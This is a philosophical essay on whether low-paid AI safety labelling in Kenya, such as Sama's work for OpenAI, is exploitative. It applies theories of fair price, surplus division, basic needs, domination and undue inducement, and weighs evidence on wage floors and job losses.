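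Harmful exploitation is easy to condemn, because harming people and using them without their consent are wrong anyway. Neither complaint applies when a stranded driver agrees to pay a passer-by a high price to pull his car out of a snowbank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that the driver is better off than he would be with no deal, but worse off than he would be with a fair one. So anyone who accuses the passer-by of exploitation needs some idea of what a fair deal would have been.

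Safety labelling usually looks more like the snowbank case, where both sides gain, than like slavery, though probably not for every worker. *Trading participation for access to health-care* (Camporesi and Mameli, 2016) points out that a medical trial can leave people worse off in the long run even if it gives them treatment they couldn't otherwise get, because the risks may outlast the treatment. Similarly, a labeller who earns a wage for five months and then has years of insomnia and depression may be worse off overall.

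Consent to a deal can also be invalid. *Uterus Transplants and the Potential for Harm* argues that commercial surrogacy in India was typically harmful exploitation, partly because clinics didn't properly inform the women and departed from accepted medical practice. A man who signs up as a "Swahili customer representative" and ends up moderating violent content could make a similar complaint. Exploitation is harder to judge when the worker knew roughly what the job involved and benefited overall.

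### The price in a competitive market

Wertheimer argued that a fair price is what something would sell for in a competitive market where both sides are well informed and neither is under undue pressure. John Locke had a similar idea in 1661. He thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. But he thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a town with normal supplies, because the higher price was the going rate there for every buyer.

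Labellers have some grounds for complaint under this test. People who knew that a job involved reading about child abuse would probably demand more than they would for labelling street scenes. Sama paid extra for explicit material, but some workers say they weren't properly told what the job involved. If so, they couldn't have judged whether the extra pay was enough. An employer with few local competitors could also pay less than a competitive market would allow.

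Wertheimer's test gives an awkward result when the market really is competitive. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply for 36 jobs, and each would otherwise earn $1.00 an hour. The employer can fill every job at barely more than $1.00, even if an hour of labels is worth $100 to the client. Nobody has lied to the applicants or singled anyone out, so the wage is fair by this test. Some platforms work roughly this way. *Discipline and Label* (2024), a social theory of data annotation, describes how they connect buyers who want the lowest possible price with workers who need to meet their basic needs, and send tasks to the lowest bids.

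Wertheimer accepted this, writing that such a price "may or may not be a 'just price', all things considered". *'Relief of oppression'* quotes his view that "Justice relates to background situations, whereas exploitation relates to transactions." In one of his examples, a firm unjustly fires a lawyer who earned $150,000, and a community college then offers him a teaching job at $30,000. The college benefits from the injustice, but it isn't treating him unfairly.

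That seems right about the college, which pays him what it would pay anyone else. It's less convincing when nearly everyone in a labour market is desperate. Some economists used to define exploitation as paying workers less than the value their labour adds at the margin. By that definition, exploitation can't happen under perfect competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a definition shouldn't settle whether competitive markets can exploit people, because that is a moral question. *Payment in challenge studies*, an article about experiments that deliberately infect volunteers, notes that many societies require a minimum wage, whatever the market price would be, because most workers have little bargaining power.

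### Dividing the surplus

Another approach is to look at how the two sides divide the gains. Suppose an hour of work is worth $10 to an employer, who pays $3 to someone who needs $2 to survive. The surplus is $8, of which the worker gets $1 and the employer $7.

Overheads complicate the calculation for outsourced work. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) quotes two defenders of sweatshops, Benjamin Powell and Matt Zwolinski, on a worker who gets $1 for making shoes that sell for about $100. They point out that most of the other $99 pays for materials, transport, advertising and the shop, rather than going to profit. Similarly, whatever workers didn't receive of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama can't be assumed to be all profit.

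Let w be the wage, r the wage in the worker's next-best job, and v the most the firm could pay after its other costs. Then:

worker's share of the surplus = (w − r)/(v − r)

Assume that w is $1.50 and r is $1.00. The table tries several figures for Sama's overheads, which are unknown.

| Overheads per hour | v | Surplus | Worker's gain | Firm's gain | Worker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $6.50 | $5.50 | $0.50 | $5.00 | 9% |
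| $8 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $0.50 | $3.00 | 14% |
| $10 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 33% |
| $11 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 | 100% |

In every row the worker takes home 12% of the $12.50, but the worker's share of the surplus ranges from 9% to 100%. The percentage of the fee that reached the workers is therefore very weak evidence of whether Sama treated them fairly, and judging that would require seeing Sama's accounts.

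The worker's share of the surplus also depends on their next-best wage. With overheads of $6, a worker who could earn $1.40 elsewhere gets 2% of the surplus, while one who could earn only $0.50 gets 17%. Judged by shares, the firm treats the more desperate worker better, although it pays them both the same.

Psychological harm should also be counted. If it would take 25 cents an hour to make up for the harm, the worker's gain falls from 50 cents to 25, and the worker's share, assuming overheads of $6, falls to 5%. If it would take 75 cents, the worker loses 25 cents an hour, and the deal no longer benefits both sides. Nobody knows the right figure, and it must vary a lot between workers.

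The biggest omission is the client. Suppose OpenAI would otherwise have paid $30 an hour, the low end of Sama's figure for a comparable American wage. Then it gained $17.50 an hour by hiring Sama, and the three parties divided the larger surplus like this:

| Overheads per hour | Total surplus | Worker | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $23.00 | 2% | 22% | 76% |
| $10 | $19.00 | 3% | 5% | 92% |

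Once OpenAI's gain is included, Sama's overheads barely change the worker's share and mainly affect how much of the rest goes to Sama. But the $17.50 is only a guess. If OpenAI would have dropped the project rather than pay more than $13 an hour, it gained 50 cents an hour, the same as the worker.

Even if every figure were known, a small share of the surplus wouldn't prove exploitation, and someone can be exploited while getting most of it. If a hiker lost in the desert values her life at $1 million and pays $1,000 for a bottle of water, she gets 99.9% of the surplus, yet the seller is plainly taking advantage of her. Shares of money also don't show who benefits more, because someone with no other income may gain more wellbeing from $1.50 than a large company does from $17.50.

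One might instead ask what two rational bargainers would agree on. The mathematician John Nash proposed the deal that maximises the product of their gains. If the worker and the firm value each extra dollar equally, they split the surplus in half. The wage is then $3.75 if overheads are $6, and $1.75 if overheads are $10.

But a poor worker needs the first few cents much more than the next few. If the worker's benefit grows only with the square root of the extra money, Nash's solution gives the worker a third of the surplus. With overheads of $10, the wage is then exactly $1.50. Bargaining theory may explain why needy people settle for less, but it's a poor guide to fairness if it sets a lower fair wage for workers because they are needy.

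### Basic needs

The philosophers Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder tie exploitation to need instead. On their view, anyone who profits from dealing with a person in need must ensure that the person gets enough to meet basic needs. Anyone who doesn't is treating that need as a chance to make money, which fails to respect the person's value.

This would count much data work in Kenya as exploitative, since few of the labellers in WageIndicator's survey earned enough to live on. An outsider could check this without knowing a firm's overheads. Ross (2015) makes a similar proposal for medicine in *Addressing Potential Exploitation in Clinical Research on Human Subjects*, arguing that taking part in a commercial trial is a form of labour and should pay at least a local living wage.

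The needs account has problems as a general theory of fair deals. Two very poor people can trade fairly even though neither can meet the other's needs, and a rich person can cheat another rich person when selling them a yacht. Small purchases are also a problem for the account, since someone who buys one apple from a stall can't owe the seller a living.

Platform clients often buy small tasks, and one who pays a few cents for a task can't reasonably owe the worker a month's income. A client could pay a rate that would support someone working full-time, but that wouldn't cover the weeks when no tasks arrive. The needs account therefore applies better to a firm that employs people for 45 hours a week, where a living wage is a reasonable minimum.

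### Power and disrespect

Nicholas Vrousalis thinks the problem is domination, in which one side uses its power over the other to enrich itself. This can be exploitation even if the price is fair. Allen Wood similarly argues that it's degrading when other people use your weaknesses for their own ends.

For data workers, this shifts attention from wages to conditions such as the one-week contract that Tighanimine and colleagues found, clients' unexplained rejections of finished work, and workers' fear of reprisals. A pay rise would not change these conditions, so even relatively well-paid workers could have a grievance.

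Richard Arneson replies that taking advantage of someone's need isn't wrong if the terms are fair. For example, nobody objects to a sandwich seller making money from hungry people. But a customer who dislikes the sandwich can complain and go to another shop, while a moderator who complains may lose the next contract and struggle to find other work. Arneson is probably right that need alone doesn't make a deal exploitative, but the power to punish complaints is a better reason to call a deal exploitative.

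Philosophers have written little specifically about data work. In *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, Susser discusses it alongside ride-hailing, personalised prices and targeted advertising. He counts a practice as exploitation if it takes advantage of people in an unfair or degrading way. A practice can be unfair because of its process, as when a platform hides how it sets pay, or because of its terms. As evidence, he cites an open letter from May 2024 in which Kenyan tech workers described watching murder, child abuse and bestiality, often for more than eight hours a day. They wrote that many of them earned less than $2 an hour.

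The workers called this "modern day slavery", which is an overstatement because they were free to quit. Susser thinks the charge of exploitation fits workers who depend on the income and lack other options, but may not fit ride-hail drivers who only want some extra cash. By that standard, the same task at the same rate could be exploitative for a full-time worker in Venezuela but not for a student in Spain who does it on weekends.

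### Past injustice

Some philosophers think that whether a low wage is exploitative depends on why the worker is poor. Hillel Steiner holds that a wage of $2 an hour is exploitative only if an earlier injustice made it possible, for instance if someone unjustly shut the worker out of better jobs. On his view, a wage that is low only because many people happen to be looking for work isn't exploitative, however little it buys.

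Thomas Pogge argues that rich democracies helped cause poverty elsewhere. They recognise almost any group that seizes power in a poor country as entitled to borrow in the people's name and sell the country's resources. This rewards coups and can leave the population to repay loans that benefited only a small elite. If Pogge is right, companies from those democracies can't treat low wages abroad as just bad luck.

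But his argument applies to nearly every company and citizen in a rich country, so it doesn't show that AI developers owe data workers anything special. Drug companies have a more direct link to the poverty of trial participants, because they lobbied for patent rules that kept medicines expensive. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it had lobbied against labour protections in a country where it buys data work.

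Zwolinski doubts that past injustice is either necessary or sufficient for exploitation. A hiker who gets lost through her own bad planning can still be exploited if her rescuer demands everything she owns. A builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house after arson profits from an injustice without exploiting the owner.

Profiting from injustice isn't always exploitation, as the builder's case shows, but it may be wrong for another reason. Camporesi and Mameli draw on Erik Malmqvist's argument that sponsors of offshore trials become complicit in injustice, because companies that benefit from poor conditions have a reason to preserve them. A company that depends on cheap labelling benefits for as long as wages stay low, whereas the builder gains nothing from more arson once the job is done. Camporesi and Mameli add that a trial participant usually faces a long chain of organisations,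 most of them with more bargaining power. The same is true of a labeller dealing with an outsourcing firm and its client.

### London's human development approach

The comparison with no deal has been used to defend a medical trial. In 2001 Discovery Laboratories proposed testing Surfaxin, a drug for newborns with a dangerous lung condition, in poor Latin American communities. The company would have modernised the intensive care units, improving care for every baby in the trial. But about 325 babies would have received a placebo, although hospitals in rich countries already used effective drugs of the same type. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration said that everyone in the trial would have been better off than without it. After critics protested, the company redesigned the trial and moved it to the United States.

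In *Justice and the Human Development Approach to International Research*, London (2005) uses the case to attack what he calls the minimalist view. On this view, a study is fair if it leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without it, brings the host community some benefit and has the community's agreement. The "fair benefits" approach, in which communities negotiate what they get in return, is one version of this view.

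His main objection is that the minimalist takes people's current situation as the starting point, and so assumes without argument that they aren't entitled to anything better. Poverty and illness often result from how a society's institutions work. He borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In the early 1980s, food production fell by 11 or 12% in Sudan and Ethiopia, 17% in Botswana and 38% in Zimbabwe. Only Sudan and Ethiopia had famines, because Botswana and Zimbabwe had rudimentary democratic institutions that supported people's incomes and brought in more food. Starving people in Sudan therefore had a claim against their own government, and people sometimes also have claims against foreigners who helped cause the problem.

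London also objects to letting bargaining decide what is fair. A poor community's needs are urgent, while a sponsor can usually go elsewhere, so the sponsor can keep nearly all the gains and still meet the minimalist's standard. The argument applies easily to data work. Remotasks announced by email that it was leaving Kenya, and its workers had no comparable way to put pressure on the company.

In place of the minimalist view, London proposes that research in a poor country is permissible only if it helps the community's own institutions meet its members' important health needs. The research should also target needs that existing knowledge can't meet equally well. The less able a community is to turn the results into lasting benefits, the more the sponsor must do to find partners who can help. Research on a gel that protects women from HIV would pass, because the gel's protection wouldn't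 depend on a man agreeing to use a condom. The Surfaxin trial fails, because existing drugs and better clinics would have helped more babies.

Labelling English text for an American chatbot looks similar to the Surfaxin trial. Labelling text for a filter that recognises incitement to violence in Swahili or Tigrinya would come closer to passing the test, because the work needs local knowledge and the filter could protect local people.

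Taken literally, though, this test would also rule out picking tea for export, which doesn't directly improve clinics or schools. London has a reason to be stricter about research, which often uses public money, medical staff and institutions that the community needs for other things. A labelling office uses few of these unless its workers become ill and need treatment in public hospitals. His rule about which projects are permissible therefore doesn't fit ordinary employment well. But his argument against using people's current situation as the standard of fairness still applies, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine.

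### How can a bad job be worse than no job?

Few people would say that an AI developer wrongs Kenyan workers if it uses software for all its safety labelling and never hires anyone in Kenya. OpenAI paid for a few dozen jobs in Nairobi and drew criticism around the world. If those workers were better off with the jobs than without them, how can OpenAI have behaved worse than a developer that hired no one there?

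What philosophers call the nonworseness claim is the idea that if you have a right not to deal with someone, then a deal that you both agree to, that benefits you both and that harms nobody else can't be morally worse than no deal. Wertheimer formulated the claim but rejected it. Zwolinski has defended it, arguing that an employer who hires a poor person already does more than morality requires. It seems unfair to give that employer an extra duty that people who do nothing don't have.

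The claim applies only to deals that benefit the worker and harm nobody else, which excludes some safety labelling. A worker who develops lasting depression may not have benefited, and the illness can also hurt a partner or children. But this answer doesn't apply to workers who benefited from the job.

A more radical reply is that the nonworseness claim is true, but doing nothing is worse than people think. If rich companies have a duty to help the global poor, a developer that hires nobody in Kenya and helps in no other way may be as blameworthy as one that pays badly. London would probably sympathize with this to some extent. The reply is consistent, but it treats a complaint about wages as a claim on a general duty to help, when the workers are asking for fair pay rather than charity.

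Faraci gives what seems to be the best answer. An employer and a worker create something together, and the question of how much of it each should get arises only once they cooperate. Nobody has to write a book with a colleague, but someone who does can't keep all the royalties on the grounds that the colleague would otherwise have had no book. If employers were simply helping their workers, a duty to pay fairly would be as bizarre as a rule Faraci imagines, under which nobody has to give to charity but anyone who gives must give at least 10% of their income.

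Powell and Zwolinski respond that workers give up any claim to more when they accept the wage. Faraci compares this with a debtor who owes $100 and offers $50. If the creditor accepts because he can't collect the rest, the debtor still owes $50. Faraci assumes part of what he needs to prove, because the debt exists before the offer, while a worker has no claim on a firm that hasn't hired anyone. But his comparison does show that agreeing to less under pressure isn't the same as freely giving up a claim.

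*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that people in many standard examples of exploitation give valid consent. If valid consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, many of these deals aren't wrong. This argument is a serious challenge when a factory worker has toured the factory and knows the wage. It is weaker when employers hide the nature of the work behind job titles and vague contracts, as several data workers say theirs did.

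Faraci also stresses that an employer has three options: hire nobody, hire on unfair terms or hire on fair terms. Hiring unfairly may do more good than hiring nobody and still be wrong, because the employer could have hired fairly. A government or campaigner may be unable to secure fair terms, so whether outsiders should stop an exploitative deal is a separate question.

OpenAI could have afforded fair terms for the workers in Nairobi more easily than Sama could. If Sama's overheads were $10 an hour, it couldn't have paid more than $2.50 an hour without losing money. OpenAI's payments to Sama would have covered about 12,000 hours of work, so an extra $1.50 an hour, enough to double the wage in the example, would have cost OpenAI about $18,000 before tax. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but it would have raised wages only if Sama had passed it on.

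Benjamin Ferguson holds that an unfair deal is exploitation only if the side that gains believes, or ought to believe, that its gains wrong the other side. OpenAI said it believed the workers were getting the full $12.50. On Ferguson's view, that belief could clear OpenAI of exploitation if it was an honest mistake, but not if it was a careless one. The mistake looks careless, since some of the fee obviously had to cover Sama's own costs.

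## Whether rules against exploitation help the workers

Even if OpenAI and Sama did exploit the labellers in Nairobi, it doesn't follow that anyone should have stopped them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer used "moral weight" for whether an exploitative deal is wrong and "moral force" for whether outsiders should intervene. An employer has to ask whether its terms are fair, while a government also has to ask what will happen to the workers if it forbids unfair terms.

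### When outsiders should leave a deal alone

Wertheimer's advice to outsiders is called the Permitted Exploitation Principle. Wenner (2014), in *Against Permitted Exploitation in Developing World Research Agreements*, sets out its conditions before arguing against it. It is wrong to interfere with an exploitative deal if:

- the deal serves the exploited person's interests, all things considered
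- it harms nobody outside the deal
- the person's decision to accept it is voluntary, informed and rational

The principle doesn't excuse the exploiter. Someone who charges a stranded driver $200 for help may be acting wrongly, but banning the deal could leave the driver in the snow.

Many data jobs probably serve the worker's interests, as the randomised trial with Sama suggests for ordinary digital work. But a labeller who ends up with lasting depression may have lost more than the wage was worth, and neither the worker nor a regulator can know in advance whether this will happen. Some workers also aren't paid for their work. According to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Outlier suspended the account of a worker who had earned about $20 to $30 comparing chatbot answers, alleging a breach of policy, and paid nothing.

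Harm to outsiders is harder to rule out. A labeller's illness can affect their family, and workers in another city may lose a contract because someone in Nairobi accepts less. The principle has to ignore losses from ordinary competition, or hardly any deal would satisfy it, but Wenner's argument against the principle depends on this kind of competition.

Data work falls short most clearly on consent, because vague contracts and misleading job titles keep workers from making an informed decision. The obvious remedy is to tell people what the work involves, which doesn't require a minimum wage. Consent is a stronger argument against regulation when an experienced labeller knows the material, copes with it and wants to renew the contract.

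Wertheimer accepted that rules can sometimes help even these workers. In his example, an employer would pay $5.00 an hour but the law requires $7.50, so the employer either hires at $7.50 or doesn't hire. He thought the law was justified if the employer was more likely to hire.

This leaves out how much the worker could lose. A worker who gets the job gains $2.50 an hour from the law, while one who doesn't loses the difference between $5.00 and the pay in the next-best job. If the next-best job pays $4.00, the law helps on average when the chance of being hired is above 29%. If it pays $1.00, the chance must be above 62%. A wage floor is therefore riskiest for people with the worst alternatives, who are often the people it is meant to protect.

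Wertheimer also gives an example of a safety rule that could backfire. Infants are safer on planes when strapped into their own seats, but evidence suggested that requiring this would lead to more infant deaths, because some parents would drive instead of buying another ticket.

### Fair benefits and the auction problem

Some research ethicists want host communities to judge the terms of a drug trial for themselves. An older requirement was that sponsors make any successful drug available to the community afterwards. Wendler and Shah (2017) point out in *Fair Benefits and Its Critics* that many trials never produce a successful drug, so the community may take the risks and get nothing.

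The "fair benefits" approach grew out of a talk the ethicist Reidar Lie gave at a workshop in Malawi in March 2001. It allows other kinds of benefit, such as better local health facilities. The study must still address local health needs, and the benefits should increase with the risks the hosts take and with how much others gain from their contribution. The hosts help decide what they receive and can compare an offer with a public record of earlier agreements.

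A data workers' union in Nairobi, for example, could compare a client's offer with the published terms of similar contracts. The industry currently often keeps working terms secret. Sama's non-disclosure agreements, for instance, could cover even hours and performance targets.

London and Zollman (2010), in *Research at the Auction Block*, object that the approach would work like an auction in which communities underbid one another. They assume that there are more possible hosts than studies and that sponsors choose the cheapest host. Even a sponsor that isn't greedy may choose this way, to fund as many studies as possible from a fixed budget. The host with the lowest costs wins and only has to underbid the host with the next-lowest, so a sponsor to whom a study is worth v can expect to keep v minus the second-lowest host's costs.

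London and Zollman also test a much stricter rule, under which a sponsor must pick one community first and abandon the study if negotiations fail. An equal split is then possible but unstable. Another community can see the terms in the public record, which was supposed to protect hosts, and offer to host a similar study for less. Both that community and the sponsor would benefit.

Wendler and Shah reply that a community judges whether an offer is fair as a jury judges guilt, and can be wrong. A desperate community's agreement therefore doesn't make a bad deal fair. This is a good answer to critics who say the fair benefits approach defines fairness as whatever the two sides agree on, but it doesn't solve the auction problem, because a community may recognise an unfair offer and still accept it for fear of losing the study. Wendler and Shah leave open whether anyone should then block the study.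 In *The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited*, Lie (2010) concedes that something is "fundamentally wrong" with the approach, which his talk inspired, but he still thinks a study can benefit its hosts without supplying a drug.

American states compete for companies in a similar way, by offering subsidies. Slattery estimates in *Bidding for Firms* that this competition raises total welfare by 30% compared with a ban on subsidies, but that most of the gains go to the companies. Bidding can send work to the places that value it most while leaving them little of the benefit.

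### A wage floor for every bidder

Wenner accepts that a rule covering only one place can hurt the people there. When the Surfaxin trial moved away from Latin America, communities there lost the medical equipment and training they had been promised. She takes this as a reason to make rules cover all or most host communities. Each community wants better terms but can't insist on them while others will accept less, just as a single worker can't hold out for higher pay when others will work for less. A minimum wage solves this collective action problem for workers, and she thinks a common minimum standard could do the same for host communities.

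Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Wenner argues that a common minimum standard isn't paternalistic, because it helps people get something they already want but can't get on their own. It could also help a sponsor that wants to offer fair terms but fears losing business to less generous competitors.

Suppose firms in two cities, A and B, bid for one labelling contract. The client will pay wages of up to $5.00 an hour, and would use software if they were any higher. Workers could earn $1.00 an hour elsewhere in city A and $1.40 in city B. Overheads and quality are the same in both. Without a wage floor, the firms underbid each other until those in B drop out at $1.40, and a firm in A wins at about that wage.

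| Wage floor | Winner | Hourly wage | Workers' gain per hour | Client's gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | about $1.40 | $0.40 | $3.60 |
| $2.50 in A only | B | just under $2.50 | $1.10 | $2.50 |
| $2.50 in both | A or B | $2.50 | $1.50 in A, or $1.10 in B | $2.50 |
| $6.00 in both | Neither | – | None | None |

If only city A has a wage floor, the work moves to city B. B's workers do well in this example only because A, their one competitor, can't bid below $2.50. If a third city with no floor offered to do the work for $1.50, B's wage would fall to about $1.50 and its workers would gain only 10 cents.

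A floor in both cities stops the underbidding, but it doesn't necessarily benefit everyone. Without the floor, workers in A were certain to win the contract and gain 40 cents an hour. With it, they gain $1.50 an hour but only if they win the contract, so they do better on average if they win more than 27% of such contracts. Wenner's argument works best when there are many contracts. A city with unreliable electricity, whose only advantage was low wages, might never win another contract and would have good reason to oppose the floor.

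The floor isn't paternalistic towards people in that city, since nobody claims to know their interests better than they do. But it makes them worse off to benefit workers elsewhere, and that also needs justifying. Wenner adds that taking part in research is generally a burden, so it's odd to complain that fewer people would get the chance. That argument is weak for labelling jobs, which people want for the income.

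Cities could also compete on terms the wage floor doesn't cover, such as higher quotas, longer unpaid hours or less counselling. In safety labelling, a wage floor without workload limits could raise pay but make the job more harmful.

### Evidence on wages and jobs

Nobody seems to have studied whether labour standards drive offshore data work away. The closest evidence comes from factories and an online labour market.

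In Indonesia in the 1990s, the government sharply raised the minimum wage while foreign activists campaigned against factories that supplied Nike, Reebok and Adidas. Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, used a compulsory government survey of manufacturers from 1990 to 1996 to separate the effects of the wage increase from those of the campaigns. They compared foreign-owned and exporting textile, clothing and shoe plants in districts that activists had targeted with such plants elsewhere.

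Real wages for unskilled workers rose by 20 to 25% more in the targeted plants, with no significant loss of jobs. But Harrison and Scorse attribute job losses of up to 10 percentage points across manufacturing to the doubling of the real minimum wage.

The campaigns may have led to fewer job losses than the minimum wage did because they targeted companies that could easily afford to pay more. Labour made up less than 5% of the price of a Nike shoe, and demand was growing. Foreign-owned plants in these industries also paid an average of only $756 a year in 1990, about half what other foreign-owned plants paid. The minimum wage also applied to manufacturers with smaller profits and no famous brand to protect.

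Even the campaigns had drawbacks. In *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), Harrison and Scorse found that targeted plants were more likely to close, but that hiring at the surviving plants made up for the lost jobs. Their later paper, *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (2010), also reports lower profits and investment. The growing plants didn't necessarily hire the people who had lost jobs, so workers can suffer serious losses even when total employment is stable. The data end in 1996, before Nike began shifting production to China, Vietnam and Cambodia.

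Studies of minimum wages in other developing countries reach conflicting results. In *Do Minimum Wages Reduce Employment in Developing Countries?*, Neumark and Munguia Corella (2019) found more consistent evidence of job losses in studies that looked at vulnerable workers and formal jobs, and in places where governments enforced a minimum high enough to affect pay. Jobs in an outsourcing firm's office fit much of this description, so a high, well-enforced minimum wage would probably eliminate some of them.

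For platform work, the best evidence comes from an experiment on an online labour market, reported in Horton's *Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (2025). About 160,000 job postings were randomly assigned a minimum hourly wage of $0, $2, $3 or $4, according to Marginal Revolution's *RCTs and the minimum wage* (2021). Neither employers nor workers knew about the experiment. With a minimum wage, fewer employers hired, but those who did paid more. An earlier post on the same blog, *The Minimum Wage in an Online Job Market* (2018), describes the fall in hiring as measurable but not large.

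Hours worked fell much more, partly because employers chose more productive workers. When the platform later introduced a minimum wage for everyone, employers still favoured more productive workers and posted far fewer low-paid jobs. This suggests that a similar minimum on a labelling platform would help experienced workers more than beginners.

### How easily data work moves

Moving a labelling project is easier than moving a shoe factory. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinationals, links Amazon to 18 data firms and Google and Microsoft to 15 each, so a large client may have several suppliers ready to take over. In 2025, Google and OpenAI cut back their work with Scale AI soon after Meta bought a stake in it, according to Sacra's investor research, *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*. They seem to have worried about a competitor's access to their data, not about workers'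 pay. A client can sometimes switch suppliers without moving the work to another country, since several outsourcing firms have operated in Kenya.

The known departures from particular countries don't show that labour standards caused them. The technology journalist Gold reported that Scale AI blamed "enhanced security protocols" for shutting Remotasks in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Meta ended its contract with Sama after years of litigation in Kenya. This led to 1,108 redundancies, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* accuses Meta of evading accountability. The timing is consistent with that accusation but doesn't establish Meta's motive. If the lawsuits contributed, this would be like the floor in city A alone, because Meta could avoid Kenyan courts by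 buying the work elsewhere.

Companies can send English text to Manila as easily as to Nairobi, but some work is tied to a place because it requires a local language, such as Tigrinya. Workers can also get around differences between countries through a black market in accounts. AlgorithmWatch found that some split their pay with the American or European owner of the account. If a pay floor covered only some countries, this trade could grow, and the account owners could take much of the increase in pay.

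Clients could afford higher minimum pay without losing most of what they save by going offshore. Doubling the take-home pay of Sama's labellers would have raised OpenAI's hourly price by about 12%, ignoring tax, and kept it below half of what Sama called a comparable American wage. Sponsors of medical research have a similar margin. Wenner cites an estimate that a full programme of tuberculosis treatment trials costs $26.6 million in an established economy and $9.9 million in a developing one, so a sponsor could spend several million dollars more on the hosts and still save money.

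Clients can replace offshore workers with American labellers, workers in another low-wage country, or software. A common minimum standard across low-wage countries would make moving the work between them less attractive and software more attractive. It might therefore speed up automation, which would reduce both workers' incomes and the number of people who have to read disturbing material.

AI developers don't seem to publish how much of their spending goes on data work. Sacra reports that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale AI in 2025, but such contracts can include highly paid specialists. Low-paid safety labelling may cost far less, as it did in OpenAI's contracts with Sama, and doubling the labellers' pay probably wouldn't make a large developer give up a project of that size. But an outsourcing firm that raised its price to cover the higher pay could lose the contract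 to a competitor that kept to the old price, so a firm that wants to pay more needs its competitors to be bound by the same minimum pay.

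## Consent, hazard pay and undue inducement

Raising labellers' pay would weaken the complaint that clients exploit them. In medical research, though, ethics committees have often worried about paying participants too much. Global Bioethics' *Resuscitating undue inducement* (2008) describes committee members who seriously debated whether $5 might overwhelm someone's judgement in a poor country and $2 would be better. It also mentions investigators in central Africa who muttered that the worry was a con to save research money. A client could use the same worry to justify low wages for data workers, so it matters whether high pay undermines consent.

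### Threats, offers and low pay

*Payment in challenge studies* applies Wertheimer's account of coercion to paid volunteers. On this account, one person coerces another by threatening to make them worse off, leaving them no reasonable choice but to give in. An offer of money isn't coercive in this sense, even when poverty makes it very hard to refuse, because someone who turns it down is no worse off than before.

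Coercion involves a threat, undue inducement involves an offer that distorts a person's judgement of a serious risk, and exploitation involves giving them too little. A worker could make all three complaints about one job, but they call for different remedies. Higher pay addresses exploitation but does not remove a threat.

Whether a proposal is a threat depends on what the worker could otherwise expect. Suppose a firm hires a woman to label street scenes and later offers her more money to label descriptions of rape. This is an offer if she can refuse and keep her old job, but it becomes a threat if her manager adds that refusing will cost her that job. The difference is harder to see when contracts run for only a few weeks, because a manager who decides on renewals may not need to tell her that refusing would cost her the job.

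### Emanuel's case against the worry

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks that charges of undue inducement are almost always mistaken. With two colleagues, he broke the idea down into elements, which Chi, Owino and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, list as follows:

- someone offers a desirable good
- the offer is excessive or irresistible
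- it leads a person to take part who otherwise wouldn't
- taking part may involve serious burdens or harm

Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please* uses a stronger third element, which requires the offer to undermine the person's judgement. This version is better because almost any wage gets people to do things they otherwise wouldn't.

Undue inducement requires every element, and Emanuel and his colleagues argue that the risk of harm is what makes it wrong. If a huge salary clouds someone's judgement and they accept a safe and pleasant job, nobody has wronged them. In *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004), Emanuel concludes that undue inducement can't occur in a trial that meets the other ethical requirements, because those requirements already rule out a substantial risk of serious harm. Cutting the payment doesn't help whether or not the risks are reasonable. If they are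 unreasonable, nobody should run the trial, even with unpaid volunteers, and if they are reasonable, it isn't wrong to use money to persuade people to accept them.

For data work, the argument shows that a client shouldn't respond to dangerous labelling by cutting the bonus. The labelling may still be unacceptable, because the argument assumes that an independent committee has already judged the risk, and most commercial labelling gets no such review.

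Largent and Lynch (2017), in *Potential Research Participants' Susceptibility to Undue Influence*, describe people who know of a personal risk that even good reviewers can't see. A woman who was abused as a child may know that labelling sexual abuse could make her ill, even if the risk to most people is acceptable. Money could then lead her to make an unreasonable decision. If she doesn't know she is vulnerable, Largent and Lynch don't count this as undue influence, because the payment can't have made her ignore a risk she didn't know about.

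### How money could still do harm

Other ethicists take the danger more seriously. *Compensation for cures* quotes Christine Grady's warning that large payments can "distort judgment and push people toward deception". Canadian research policy, as quoted in *Ethical Considerations Regarding Financial Incentives in Plastic Surgery-Related Health Research*, forbids incentives so attractive that they encourage "reckless disregard of risks".

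Paid volunteers might also hide their psychiatric history or join several studies at once, according to *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*. Labellers could similarly conceal a history of depression from an outsourcing firm, or take disturbing tasks on several platforms, so that no single client could limit their total exposure.

Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, make the most recent case for keeping incentives small. They accept that large payments don't seem to change how people perceive risk, and may even make them more cautious. They also accept that some people lie to get into paid studies, but doubt that smaller payments would reduce the lying.

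Al and colleagues object that money can get people to act against their own will. For example, someone who distrusts a research institution and doesn't want to take part may be unable to resist the payment. Even if this person understands the study perfectly and comes to no harm, Al and colleagues think the payment is wrong if the person would later feel that the decision wasn't really their own. They suggest using regret and dropout rates as rough signs of this, and limiting incentives to €100 until there is better evidence.

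*Ethics of Buying DNA* describes a similar worry about paying people to do things they find humiliating. The worry could apply to a devout worker who labels pornography. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyans are still doing low-paid work behind sex chatbots, and the worry could apply to some of them too.

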